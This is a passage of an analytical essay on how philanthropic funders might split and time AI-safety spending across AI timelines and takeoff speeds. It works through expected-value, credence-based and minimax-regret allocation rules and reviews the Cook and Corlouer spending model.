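Cotton-Barratt tried to quantify a similar comparison for AI timelines, between work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 and work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years out. He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, to estimate each part of the comparison.

In his first model, today's work has no effect on how much work others do later. The researchers' median estimates were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that late AI would eventually receive ten times as much total effort. Since 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, extra work on early AI is about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI. In his second model, extra work attracts proportionally more work each year until the deadline, so its value depends on how much work each problem has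 received so far. The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes extra work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. The individual estimates varied widely. In the first model, taking the lowest answer to every question gives 0.12, and taking the highest gives 153. He warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's could turn a definite preference for early AI into a definite preference for late AI. But he concluded that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity aimed at one scenario is therefore often better than a typical opportunity aimed at the other.

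### How good the future would be

Both of Cotton-Barratt's models treat success as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which is also about timelines, drops that assumption. In it, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies probably does so first, in a world much like the present one. By 2035 China has a substantial chance of leading, and by 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

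Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways of doing good. Takeover impact is how much work cuts the risk of AI takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without one. Trajectory impact is how much work improves a future without takeover, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI, multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens. They measure value on a scale where 0 is a future in which AI has taken over and 1 is the best achievable future.

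To estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, they assume that almost all the expected value lies in futures close to the best one. For each date, they then multiply four probabilities, each conditional on the ones listed above it. The table gives their estimates, with probabilities in percent.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
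|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76 | 80 | 75 | 80.1 | 86.5 | 80.1 |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97 | 96 | 95 | 98.5 | 97 | 95.5 |
| People with good enough values have power | 57 | 65 | 55 | 16 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| Those people reflect well and can bargain with others | 50 | 55 | 40 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

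For Taylor, a future without takeover is worth 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 times as much on the 2035 timeline as on the 2027 one. For MacAskill the ratio is 0.068 ÷ 0.044 = 1.54. A project that would cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore have to cut it by more than 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill) on the 2027 timeline to have higher leverage there. MacAskill's values are about a quarter of Taylor's for 2035 and a fifth for 2027, but this hardly affects the comparison between dates, because only the ratios matter.

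The published figures for 2045 are less reliable. Taylor's four probabilities for that date multiply to about 0.157, but the note gives 0.14. Her ratio of 2035 to 2045 is therefore about 1.75, not the published 1.93. This correction doesn't change the order of the dates.

Forethought calls the note rough, and both authors call some of their inputs guesses or say they are unsure of them. They initially expected the longest timelines to have the best futures. After the exercise, they thought that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily rank 2027 highest. They regard the method as the main result, so a funder should use the four questions and be wary of quoting 1.29 or 1.54 as findings.

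Takeover impact also depends on how far work can cut the risk, which varies with who does the work. Taylor and MacAskill think that people who already know the field and can start skilled work at once could plausibly reduce the risk so much more on the 2027 timeline that this makes up for the less valuable future. Money probably does more on the 2035 timeline, because few projects could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. For trajectory impact they tentatively favor 2045. They expect takeover to be less likely on that timeline, though they can't tell whether people will be better placed to improve the future. Another two decades would bring better understanding, but the people who worry about these problems now would probably lose their unusually close contact with the leading companies.

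### From dates to speeds

Some of the difference between the 2027 and 2035 estimates reflects a difference in takeoff speed. Forethought expects later takeoffs to be slower, partly because the fastest feedback loop, in which AI improves software, is likely to be automated before the slower ones that run through chip design and chip factories. Taylor's estimate for concentrated power is the easiest to break down because she gave its inputs.

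She combines the odds that the United States or China gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate every other country) with the risk that a tiny group then seizes control of the winner. For 2027 she gives the United States 85% and China 10%, with a 22% risk of an American coup and about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if China wins. The total risk is 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50% = 23.7%, which leaves about 76%, as in the table. For 2045 she gives the United States 35% and China 50%, and she lowers the American coup risk to 7% because takeoff is slower and the world is better prepared.

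The American coup risk depends mostly on takeoff speed, and the odds between the countries depend mostly on the date. If we treat the 22% coup risk as the risk in a fast takeoff and the 7% risk as the risk in a slow one, the 2035 odds (55% and 30%) give a 73% chance of avoiding concentrated power in a fast takeoff and 81% in a slow one. A late, fast takeoff, which Kokotajlo thinks possible, does worst, at 67% (the 2045 odds with the 22% coup risk). An early, slow takeoff would give 89%. Taylor's published row runs only from 75% to 80% because later dates bring both a slower takeoff and a stronger China, and the two effects largely cancel. Combining the figures this way overstates the effect of speed, because better preparation accounts for part of the fall in coup risk. It also ignores that a faster takeoff would probably make a decisive lead more common.

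Several of the note's other considerations apply to takeoff speed with little change. A fast takeoff probably raises the risk of AI takeover, so there is more risk to reduce. But the most promising protections use weaker, trusted AI systems to check stronger ones, which works less well when abilities jump quickly. A slow takeoff also gives funders time to hire large numbers of AI workers for safety research.

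Arguments about how long we have before takeoff do not carry over to how long takeoff lasts. Money and membership in the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's funding and people, have grown by roughly 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply them by two to six, but that growth would happen before takeoff starts, whether takeoff is fast or slow.

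### A checklist for estimating leverage

A funder can go through these steps for each project, once for each takeoff speed.

1. Name the project and what it uses up. Money, experienced researchers and political goodwill run short at different times, so they need separate estimates.
2. Write down a start date for takeoff along with the speed, and check that the project could finish. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that on a two-year timeline there is no point in trying to build a European alternative to American AI, while on a ten-year timeline it might be the most important project of all.
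3. Estimate how large the risk would be without the project.
4. Estimate how much work others will do on this particular problem before the deadline, including AI labor and the companies' own work.
5. Estimate what share of the risk would disappear if that total grew by 1%. This is the tractability.
6. Multiply the cut in risk by the value of the future at that speed and date.
7. Add any effect the project has on takeoff speed itself, and any use it would have at the other speeds. Researchers who train for a short timeline can move to other problems if AI takes longer.
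8. Ask a second person to fill in the same steps without seeing the first answers. If the ranking changes, the estimates are too weak to justify a lopsided choice.

The most common error is to estimate how neglected a scenario is (the fourth step) but ignore tractability (the fifth). Suppose other people will do 2,000 researcher-years of work on a problem in a fast takeoff and 20,000 in a slow one, and a project would add ten. It raises the total by 0.5% in the fast case and 0.05% in the slow one, so neglectedness alone makes the project look ten times as valuable in the fast case. Suppose also that the risk is 30% in the fast case and 10% in the slow one, and that 1% more work removes 0.2% of the risk in either case. The project then cuts the risk by 0.03 percentage points in the fast case and 0.001 in the slow one, a thirtyfold difference. But if people have to rush the work in a fast takeoff,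 and 1% more of it removes only 0.005% of the risk, the project cuts the risk there by only 0.00075 points, less than in the slow case.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that very large differences in tractability are rarer than people suppose. For one problem to be a hundred times as tractable as another, it must be unusually tractable, returns must depart strongly from the logarithmic rule, or there must be no feasible plan for the other. A fast takeoff can easily leave a project without a feasible plan. The four-year licensing law would have no feasible plan even if only three people were working on it, but a safety test that a company could run on its next model might still be ready in time.

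## Calculating how to split a budget

A funder with a probability and a leverage estimate for each takeoff speed can calculate a split with simple arithmetic. It is harder to judge how quickly the good uses for each kind of spending will run out, and to find out how much others are spending.

### The rule

Let p be the probability of a takeoff scenario, x the money spent on it, and k × f(x) the good that this money does if the scenario turns out to be real. The function f gives the shape of the returns, and k is the scenario's leverage. The funder has a fixed budget and wants the largest possible expected good:

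expected good = the sum, over all scenarios, of p × k × f(x)

If the last dollar spent on slow takeoff does less expected good than one more dollar would do on fast takeoff, moving it raises the total. The funder can keep moving dollars until no move helps. At that point p × k × f′(x) is the same for every scenario that gets money, where f′(x) is the good done by one more dollar. A scenario gets nothing if even its first dollar would do less expected good than that shared value.

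With linear returns, each dollar spent on a scenario does as much as the one before, so the best split puts the whole budget into the scenario with the highest p × k.

Cotton-Barratt expects logarithmic returns when nobody knows how hard a problem is. In that case f′(x) = 1/x, so p × k / x is equal across scenarios when each scenario's share of the budget is proportional to its p × k.

Both cases belong to a family in which one more dollar does k × x^(−n) of good. Marginal values are then equal when each share is proportional to (p × k)^(1/n). Returns are logarithmic when n = 1. If n is 0.5, four times the money does twice as much good. If n is 2, doubling the money halves the gap between the good it does and the most that any amount of money could do.

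Published guesses about n are hard to find. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* suggests that giving ten times as much money to a single focus area might accomplish only twice as much good. That would put n at about 0.7, since 10^0.3 is about 2. This is a rough remark about charitable causes in general, so it is weak evidence for any particular kind of AI safety work.

In this invented example, the probabilities (p) of a fast, intermediate and slow takeoff are 30%, 45% and 25%, and the leverage figures (k) are 3, 2 and 1, so p × k is 0.90, 0.90 and 0.25. The table shows the best split in percent (the last row adds up to 101 because of rounding).

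| How quickly returns diminish | Fast | Intermediate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0.5 | 48 | 48 | 4 |
| n = 0.7 | 46 | 46 | 7 |
| n = 1 (logarithmic) | 44 | 44 | 12 |
| n = 2 | 40 | 40 | 21 |

Fast takeoff gets the same share of the budget as intermediate takeoff because its higher leverage offsets its lower probability. The split is more even when returns diminish faster.

With linear returns, the first two scenarios would tie, and the funder could put the whole budget on either. If the probability of a fast takeoff then rose from 30% to 31% and that of an intermediate one fell to 44%, the whole budget would have to go to fast takeoff. When a one-point change in a forecast moves an entire budget, the assumption of linear returns is probably wrong.

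The k in this formula must exclude crowding, the effect of other people's work on the value of one more dollar, because x already accounts for it. Under logarithmic returns, k measures how much good a 1% increase in the total work on a scenario would do. In the leverage checklist, that is the size of the risk, times the share of it that 1% more work would remove, times the value of the future. If a funder uses a leverage estimate that is already higher for neglected scenarios and also enters other people's spending, they count neglect twice.

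### Counting other people's money

The 44/44/12 split is the best division of the field's total future spending, but any one funder controls only part of that money. For example, a funder might have $40 million while others are putting $5 million into fast takeoff, $25 million into intermediate and $30 million into slow.

With logarithmic returns, the value of the next million is p × k / x. That is 0.90 / 5 = 0.18 for fast takeoff, 0.90 / 25 = 0.036 for intermediate, and 0.25 / 30 = 0.008 for slow. The first $20 million therefore goes to fast takeoff, which brings it level with intermediate at $25 million. Because the two have the same p × k, the funder divides the remaining $20 million equally between them. In total, the funder adds $30 million to fast takeoff, $10 million to intermediate and nothing to slow, which brings the field's spending to $35 million, $35 million and $30 million.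 Slow takeoff still has more than its ideal share, but the funder can't take other people's money out. Adding to slow takeoff would make sense only if the funder's own budget exceeded about $186 million.

A funder who applied the ideal percentages to its own $40 million would spend about $18 million, $18 million and $5 million, and achieve 91% of the gain. It would lose the other 9% by funding slow-takeoff work that already has too much money and giving too little to fast-takeoff work.

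For the same reason, a small donor should usually choose one scenario. A gift of $100,000 hardly changes the value of the next dollar in either scenario, so the donor's returns are close to linear, and in this example the whole gift should go to fast takeoff.

"Other people's money" has to include what they will spend later, until it is too late to help. Grant databases list past grants, so they omit the surge of company and government spending that a longer takeoff would allow. If that surge brought the intermediate total to $100 million instead of $25 million, the funder should put all $40 million into fast takeoff.

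These totals are hard to find even for present spending. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society put more weight on AI arriving early than its probability alone would justify. He thinks people already working on AI risk are hedging strongly in that direction, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on it, but he isn't sure because it is hard to know what the whole portfolio looks like. His essay is about timelines, and nobody seems to know the totals by takeoff speed any better. If other people were spending $25 million on fast takeoff instead of $5 million, the best addition would be 20, 20 and 0.

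Other funders may also react. If the funder behind the original $5 million responds to the new $30 million by moving its own money to slow takeoff, the field ends up with 30, 35 and 35. In effect, $5 million of the new money has paid for slow-takeoff work. Two large funders who disagree about takeoff speed can offset much of each other's spending this way. They can limit this by agreeing in advance what share of each project each will pay.

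### Work that helps at every speed

Some projects are useful in more than one scenario. Sarma and colleagues expect several investments to be worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a technology unlike today's. They list technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track what AI can do, and forums where countries can coordinate. They are writing about arrival dates, but much of the list would also help at different takeoff speeds.

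To compare a general project with a specialized one, a funder adds up the general project's value across all scenarios. Suppose a dollar of general work is worth a fraction g of a specialized dollar in each scenario. After the funder spends its $40 million, the field has $35 million for fast takeoff, $35 million for intermediate and $30 million for slow. Another $1 million of specialized work is then worth 0.026 in fast takeoff, 0.026 in intermediate or 0.008 in slow. These values add up to 0.060, so $1 million of general work is worth 0.060g. General work is therefore the better buy if g is above 0.026 / 0.060, or about 43%.

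Before that money arrived, work on fast takeoff had only $5 million, and general work would have had to be 80% as useful as specialized work to be the better choice. General projects look best when no scenario is badly short of money.

The fraction also varies from scenario to scenario. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. An institution that takes five years to build might be 60% as useful as specialized work in the two longer takeoffs and useless in an early, fast one. Another million spent on it would then be worth 0.6 × (0.026 + 0.008) = 0.020, less than the 0.026 from specialized work.

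### Spending that changes the probabilities

The formula treats p as fixed, but some grants try to change it, for example by supporting a treaty that would limit how fast companies can automate AI research. In the earlier example, a slow takeoff ends well 20 percentage points more often than a fast one. If k is also in percentage points, the 0.026 above means that $1 million raises the chance of a good ending by 0.026 points. To match that, a $1 million grant with no other benefit would have to move about 0.13 percentage points of probability from fast to slow takeoff, since 0.13 × 0.20 = 0.026. Nobody can measure a change that small, but the figure is still useful for judging proposals, because anyone who says that a $1 million campaign is better than research is claiming that it would shift the probability by at least that much.

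Published forecasts are not much help in splitting a budget. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change that figure. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how AI would develop under a different investment plan or diplomatic strategy.

If the funder expects its campaign for a slow takeoff to succeed, it should also change how it splits the rest of its budget. If the campaign moves ten points of probability, so that the three scenarios stand at 20%, 45% and 35%, the best split of the field's money changes from 44/44/12 to 32/49/19. Preparing for a slow takeoff and trying to bring one about make each other more valuable, so a funder who evaluates one grant at a time can miss a good plan that combines them. The risk is that the campaign fails after the funder has shifted money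 toward preparing for a slow takeoff.

### When small amounts achieve nothing

A research team that needs twenty people may produce almost nothing with five. Returns then follow an S-curve, and equalizing marginal value across the two scenarios is no longer enough to find the best split, because the worst split can also meet that condition.

Suppose two scenarios have the same p × k, and the project in each achieves x² / (x² + 900) of its potential, where x is in millions, so $30 million gets it halfway. With a budget of $20 million, putting everything into one scenario achieves 0.31, while an even split achieves 0.10 in each, for a total of 0.20. The even split is worse even though it seems to satisfy the rule, since the next dollar is worth the same in both scenarios. With $100 million, the even split achieves 1.47, compared with 0.92 for putting everything into one scenario. The even split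 is better above a budget of about $42 million.

Small funders facing returns like these should pool their money on one project, even if they have no strong opinion about which scenario matters more. They should also check how much money each project has already received from others, because funding a project past the steep part of its returns curve brings ordinary diminishing returns.

Cotton-Barratt advises replacing the logarithmic rule with a direct model of a problem's difficulty when people have a better idea of how difficult it is. They usually do when a project has a known budget and staff list.

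### Splitting by credence

Coefficient Giving generally allocates money among causes according to how credible it finds each of several worldviews overall. A worldview here is a set of assumptions about what matters and how change happens. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews. One favors measurable gains for people alive today, one favors preventing global catastrophes, one favors scientific progress, and one counts animals' welfare. Coefficient Giving accepts that dividing money this way will fail to maximize impact by any one standard.

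*Worldview Diversification* (2016), by Holden Karnofsky, one of the organization's co-founders, uses the moral status of chickens as an example. Some people think chickens have essentially no moral significance compared with humans, and others would count a chicken as 1% to 10% of a human, or more. No experiment can settle that question, and the answer can reverse the ranking of causes.

All three takeoff speeds fall inside the catastrophe worldview, so Coefficient Giving's approach does not require a particular split between them. A funder who applied the same method to takeoff speeds would divide the field's money by credence, 30/45/25, and ignore leverage. With the numbers above and logarithmic returns, dividing $100 million this way does as much expected good as dividing $93 million optimally.

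That is a modest loss in return for not having to rely on k, which is the hardest input to estimate. k also depends partly on moral judgments. The main danger in a fast takeoff might be that AI seizes control, and in a slow one that a few people gradually gain too much power while most others lose their jobs. There is no agreed way to compare those harms. Coefficient Giving adds that working in several areas makes it easier to move money when the evidence changes.

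However, how fast AI will improve is a question of fact. People who disagree about it can usually agree on a unit, such as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so the moral argument for diversifying that Coefficient Giving finds most compelling mostly doesn't apply. Its argument from diminishing returns applies, but f already accounts for it. The usual financial reason to diversify is weak for philanthropists because, as the organization notes, they face nothing equivalent to bankruptcy.

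The method does much worse if the funder applies it only to its own money. If others spend $5 million, $25 million and $30 million, splitting the funder's $40 million by credence adds $12 million, $18 million and $10 million, and achieves 81% of the best possible gain. Bringing the whole field as close as possible to 30/45/25 instead adds $23 million, $17 million and nothing, and achieves 98%. Coefficient Giving says it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on a single area.

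### Planning to do reasonably well everywhere

Robust planning looks for actions that perform reasonably well in many plausible futures. Sarma and colleagues recommend it because we don't know when AGI will arrive. They start from a common argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If AGI arrives early and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe. If it arrives late, governments still have the expertise and testing facilities they built up.

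They also present the case against that argument. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't be spent on present problems. Badly designed rules can favor large companies over startups, hold back open-source work and discourage research whose absence nobody will notice. Taken to extremes, the argument can justify almost any amount of precaution, because there is always some possible catastrophe to cite. They conclude that planners should look first for investments that help in every scenario, and should say openly when a policy makes sense only on a particular timeline.

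This is good advice for choosing projects, but a funder can't use it to calculate percentages. Minimax regret, a criterion from decision theory with a similar aim, does give percentages. For each possible split, the funder calculates the regret in each scenario, which is the gap between what the split achieves and what the best plan for that scenario alone would have achieved. The funder then picks the split whose largest regret is smallest.

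With logarithmic returns and $100 million, the regret in each scenario is k × ln(100 / x). The 44/44/12 split has a regret of 2.5 in a fast takeoff, 1.6 in an intermediate one and 2.1 in a slow one. A 51/36/13 split has a regret of 2.0 in all three, which is the lowest maximum of any split. The table compares the three rules. "Worth" is the size of the budget that would do the same expected good if split in the best way.

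| Rule | Split of $100 million | Worth | Best use of $40 million when others spend 5, 25 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 44 / 44 / 12 | $100 million | 30 / 10 / 0 |
| Credence | 30 / 45 / 25 | $93 million | 23 / 17 / 0 |
| Minimax regret | 51 / 36 / 13 | $99 million | 27 / 13 / 0 |

Expected value and minimax regret agree closely here by coincidence. Minimax regret does not use probabilities, which makes it attractive to an official who would have to answer for a failure in any scenario, or to a board that can't agree on a forecast. It would still give fast takeoff a 51% share of the budget if everyone thought that scenario had a 5% chance. If the other two scenarios had probabilities of 45% and 50%, that split would be worth only $67 million.

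Minimax regret also depends on how the funder draws up the list of scenarios. If the funder divides "under one year" into "under a month" and "one to twelve months," and each has a leverage of 3 and needs its own kind of work, the share for fast takeoff rises from 51% to 73%, although nobody has learned anything new. Expected value keeps the share at 44%, because the two parts split the same 30% probability.

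Regret in this technical sense is different from the feeling. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says it is a mistake to choose the plan that minimizes regret over the one that does the most good. People imagine having wasted years on a long project that AI made obsolete, but feeling like a "chump" afterwards does not show that the decision was wrong when they made it. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought the same feeling would discourage people from preparing for AI that came soon, because it probably wouldn't come soon and twenty years of work would then look silly. The scenario that funders neglect for fear of embarrassment therefore seems to depend on which forecasts are popular.

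Ord advises governments to prepare separately for each timescale that experts find credible. He compares their situation to living near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which would be ready only if the eruption comes later. It needs both projects to be prepared for either case.

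### Which inputs matter most

Under logarithmic returns, doubling p and doubling k have the same effect on a scenario's share, so the importance of each estimate depends on how wrong it could be. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from his colleagues that give some idea of the possible error, although they concerned early and late AI arrival rather than takeoff speed. Their estimates of how likely early AI was, compared with late AI, ranged from 0.17 to 1.7, a factor of ten. Estimates of how relevant present work was ranged from 0.5 to 3, a factor of six, and estimates of how much more total work late AI would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30, a factor of 21.

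The last two are parts of leverage as a funder would normally estimate it, crowding included. Multiplying the extremes gives about a 130-fold range for leverage, compared with a tenfold range for probability. Part of that difference may come from the method, since the group discussed only the probabilities before answering. Uncertainty about the range of possible difficulty mattered much less. If one problem's difficulty could span six powers of ten and the other's only three, the comparison changes by a factor of two.

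In the example, a funder who uses probabilities of 30/45/25 when the right ones are 38/33/29 (the average suggested for the three takeoff bands) wastes the equivalent of 3% of the budget. One who uses a leverage of 3 for fast takeoff when the right figure is 10 wastes about 15%. The waste grows when returns diminish slowly, because the formula raises p × k to the power 1/n. At n = 0.5, correcting the leverage from 3 to 10 would raise fast takeoff's share from 48% to 91%.

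The exact percentages matter much less. In the example, splits of 35/53/12 and 40/40/20 are each worth about $98 million out of $100 million. Grantmakers would do better to debate whether fast takeoff's leverage is 3 or 10 than whether it deserves 44% or 40% of the budget. A split like 43.9/43.9/12.2 is falsely precise, because its inputs must have been guesses to one digit.

Averaging ratios can also hide the uncertainty. Suppose one adviser thinks a dollar does nine times as much good in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, and another thinks the reverse. The average of 9 and 1/9 is about 4.6, so a dollar seems to do 4.6 times as much good in a fast takeoff. But if the funder averages the slow-to-fast ratios instead, a dollar seems to do 4.6 times as much good in a slow takeoff. Cotton-Barratt warns in a footnote against taking the expectation of such ratios. The funder should first average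 the advisers' estimates of the good done in each scenario, in the same units, and then divide.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to judge an existing split. Suppose a field spends 80% of its money on fast takeoff, 10% on intermediate and 10% on slow, and the probabilities of those scenarios are 30%, 45% and 25%. With logarithmic returns, that split makes sense only if leverage is 12 times as high in a fast takeoff as in an intermediate one, and nearly 7 times as high as in a slow one. If a grantmaker wouldn't defend those ratios, either their forecast differs from this one or their split is wrong.

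## Deciding how much to spend now and how much to hold back

A funder who has divided a budget among the three takeoff speeds still has to decide how much of it to spend this year. Invested money grows, and a funder who waits learns more about AI before choosing grants. But organizations take years to build, and money still unspent when takeoff ends is too late to protect anyone. The published models of this choice start from a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and they either treat takeoff as a brief last phase or leave it out.

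### One funder with two things to buy

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) gives the most detailed model. In it, one funder controls all of a community's money for AI risk and wants AGI to go well. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and some on influence over the people building AGI, and keeps the rest invested. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence covers anything from personal contacts at an AI company to a new law.

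Let M be the funder's money, R the stock of research, I the stock of influence, and a and b the yearly spending on research and influence. A prime marks the change per year:

M′ = r × M − a − b

R′ = a^η × R^α − λ × R

I′ = b^η × I^α × c − λ × I

The first equation describes a bank account that earns interest at rate r. The account starts with $4 billion, and r falls from 20% a year toward 8.5%, the historical return on shares in large American companies.

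In the other two equations, η, α and λ take separate values for research and influence. The exponent η makes returns diminish within a year. It is 0.3 for research, so doubling a year's spending adds 23% more research (2^0.3 = 1.23), and 0.2 for influence, so doubling adds 15%. Because returns diminish this sharply, a funder gets more by spreading its spending over several years. Spending $100 million on research in one year produces 4 units, while spending $10 million in each of ten years produces about 20, not counting losses as work goes out of date.

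A positive α means having more of something makes the next unit cheaper. Cook and Corlouer use 0 for research and 0.3 for influence, since people who are already trusted find it easier to win more trust. The loss rate λ is 3% a year for research and 25% for influence, so influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years. The factor c stands for competition. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy 2% as much.

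Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

S = (0.6 × R^ρ + 0.4 × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ were 1, enough research could fully replace influence. They choose 0.3, because they think the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

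Here S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance, and l sets how steep the curve is. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so it averages over the possible dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−d × t) dt

The arrival distribution p(t) is a log-normal curve through two points that the user picks, such as 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2030. The discount rate d is 2% a year and allows for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. The best spending schedule is the one with the highest U, found numerically.

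The model can also include a fire alarm, which means that some time before AGI arrives, the funder learns exactly how long is left and spends part of its remaining money at a steady rate until then. Whatever that money buys counts toward preparedness. The inputs are guesses that the alarm would leave half a year, that the funder could spend only 10% of its money in that time, and that the exponent on spending for hurried research is 0.05. Ten times as much emergency money would then speed up research by only about 12% (10^0.05 = 1.12).

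### Between 5% and 35% a year

The table shows average annual spending from 2022 to 2030 under the best schedule, as a share of the funder's capital. The figure in brackets is how much higher U is under the best schedule than under constant spending of 4% a year. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
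|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

The spending rates are approximate, and Cook and Corlouer elsewhere give 6.5% for the hard 2050 case. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3% in 2022, so all of these rates would mean spending more. In each case, about half of the money goes to research and half to influence.

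The highest and lowest spending rates are both in the hard row. A funder facing a hard problem starts on the flat left end of the S-curve. The funder has to spend fast to reach the steep part in time if AGI is near, but can let the money grow first if AGI is decades away. The amount of starting money matters for the same reason. With ten times as much, the best spending rate is much higher and U rises from 0.32 to 0.67. With a tenth as much, U falls to 0.09.

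The best spending rate depends on how many years are left, so the 2030 column is the closest to present forecasts. In October 2022, a median of 2030 was a little over seven years away. The mid-2032 median used for the table of dates and speeds is now less than six years away. Funders who followed the column literally would spend at least a quarter of their capital this year.

Cook's later simulation gives a reason to spend more slowly. He replaced nearly all the single guesses, including the one for the return on investments, with ranges, and looked for a simple rule that did well across them. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage rule was about 8% a year until 2030 and about 6% afterwards. He ran few samples and called the results preliminary. Still, once the inputs are treated as uncertain, there seems to be little case for spending a quarter or more at once,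 but some case for spending more than the 3% spent in 2022.

In the fire-alarm results, U rises by 36% with a short alarm, in which the funder spends 10% of its money over six months, and by 56% with a long one, in which it spends 20% over a year. Having an alarm also makes it best to spend more before it sounds, probably because a funder who can use leftover money in an emergency is in effect richer.

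### Doubts about the model

The fire-alarm gains contain an error. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had modeled the same problem as a game between funders, noticed that the value of emergency spending depends on the unit used to count money. If the equations count in millions of dollars, $100 million of research money buys 32% as much in an emergency year as in a normal one (100^0.05 ÷ 100^0.3). If they count in dollars, it buys 1% as much, and if they count in billions, 178%. Cook replied that the main results assume no emergency spending, so the error does not affect the table above. It does affect the 36% and 56% gains, and a funder can conclude from them only that a warning has some value.

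The inputs also date from 2022. Cook and Corlouer got their $4 billion by assuming that AI would receive about 15% of a community fortune of $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after they published. Without his money, the community's capital had grown by about 7% a year since 2015, compared with their figure of 21%. They tested slower growth and found that the best spending rate falls, though not as far as the community's actual spending rate. Cook said he had thought about each input for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

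Cook and Corlouer think their biggest omission is research funded by others, especially if AGI is far off. They also assume that spending cannot delay AGI, which removes one of the main reasons to fund policy work in a slow takeoff. Another commenter suspected that good projects are limited, so spending much faster would waste money or give funders a reputation for extravagance. The model has no such limit, since every extra dollar buys something.

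The strangest result comes from an alternative version of the model in which the funder builds general capacity, such as skills, people and trust, and then uses it up on urgent work that soon goes out of date. In every case, the heaviest use begins after the most likely arrival date of AGI, which led one commenter to ask whether this was a reason to reject the model. The arithmetic is sound. Near the peak of the arrival curve, the probability of AGI falls slowly from year to year while capacity grows by 20% to 40% a year, so it is better to wait until the probability falls faster than capacity grows. But hardly any community could sustain such growth for decades, and the log-normal curve gives almost no probability to AGI arriving in the next few years. A funder who takes seriously the 35% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2029 shouldn't treat this result as a reason to wait.

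### The value of leftover money and of better forecasts

In an earlier, simpler model by Michael Dickens, the best spending rates are much lower. A funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing how much will be enough. With a median AGI date around 2050, spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year. With a median a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that.

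The gap comes mainly from the value of leftover money in each model. In Dickens's model, money that remains after AGI arrives safely does further good, while in Cook and Corlouer's it is worth nothing. When Dickens left out this value in an earlier draft, the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it. A funder therefore needs to judge whether a charitable dollar will still matter after a successful takeoff. If AI makes goods abundant or existing wealth meaningless, the higher spending rates are more appropriate.

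Cook also calculated how much a funder gains from a better forecast, comparing median arrival dates of 2027 and 2039. If a funder is certain of the early date, then learns that the late one is right and adjusts its spending, U rises by 35% in the main model and 45% in the capacity model. The opposite correction raises U by about 20% in both models. Wrongly expecting short timelines does more harm because the funder spends money early that could have grown. But moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the early date hardly changes the best spending schedule, so funders who are already unsure gain little from small revisions to their forecasts.

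### When a reserve works

None of these models includes takeoff speed. The closest parameter is the length of the fire alarm, which Cook and Corlouer estimate by asking how far a reckless company would be behind a careful one that had built AGI and was holding it back. Their estimate is half a year, with a 90% range from one month to two years. They also suggest that someone who expects a slow takeoff should treat it as a long alarm during which research money achieves more than usual. Whether a reserve is useful then depends on whether the funder recognizes the takeoff, has time to move the money, and can find work worth funding.

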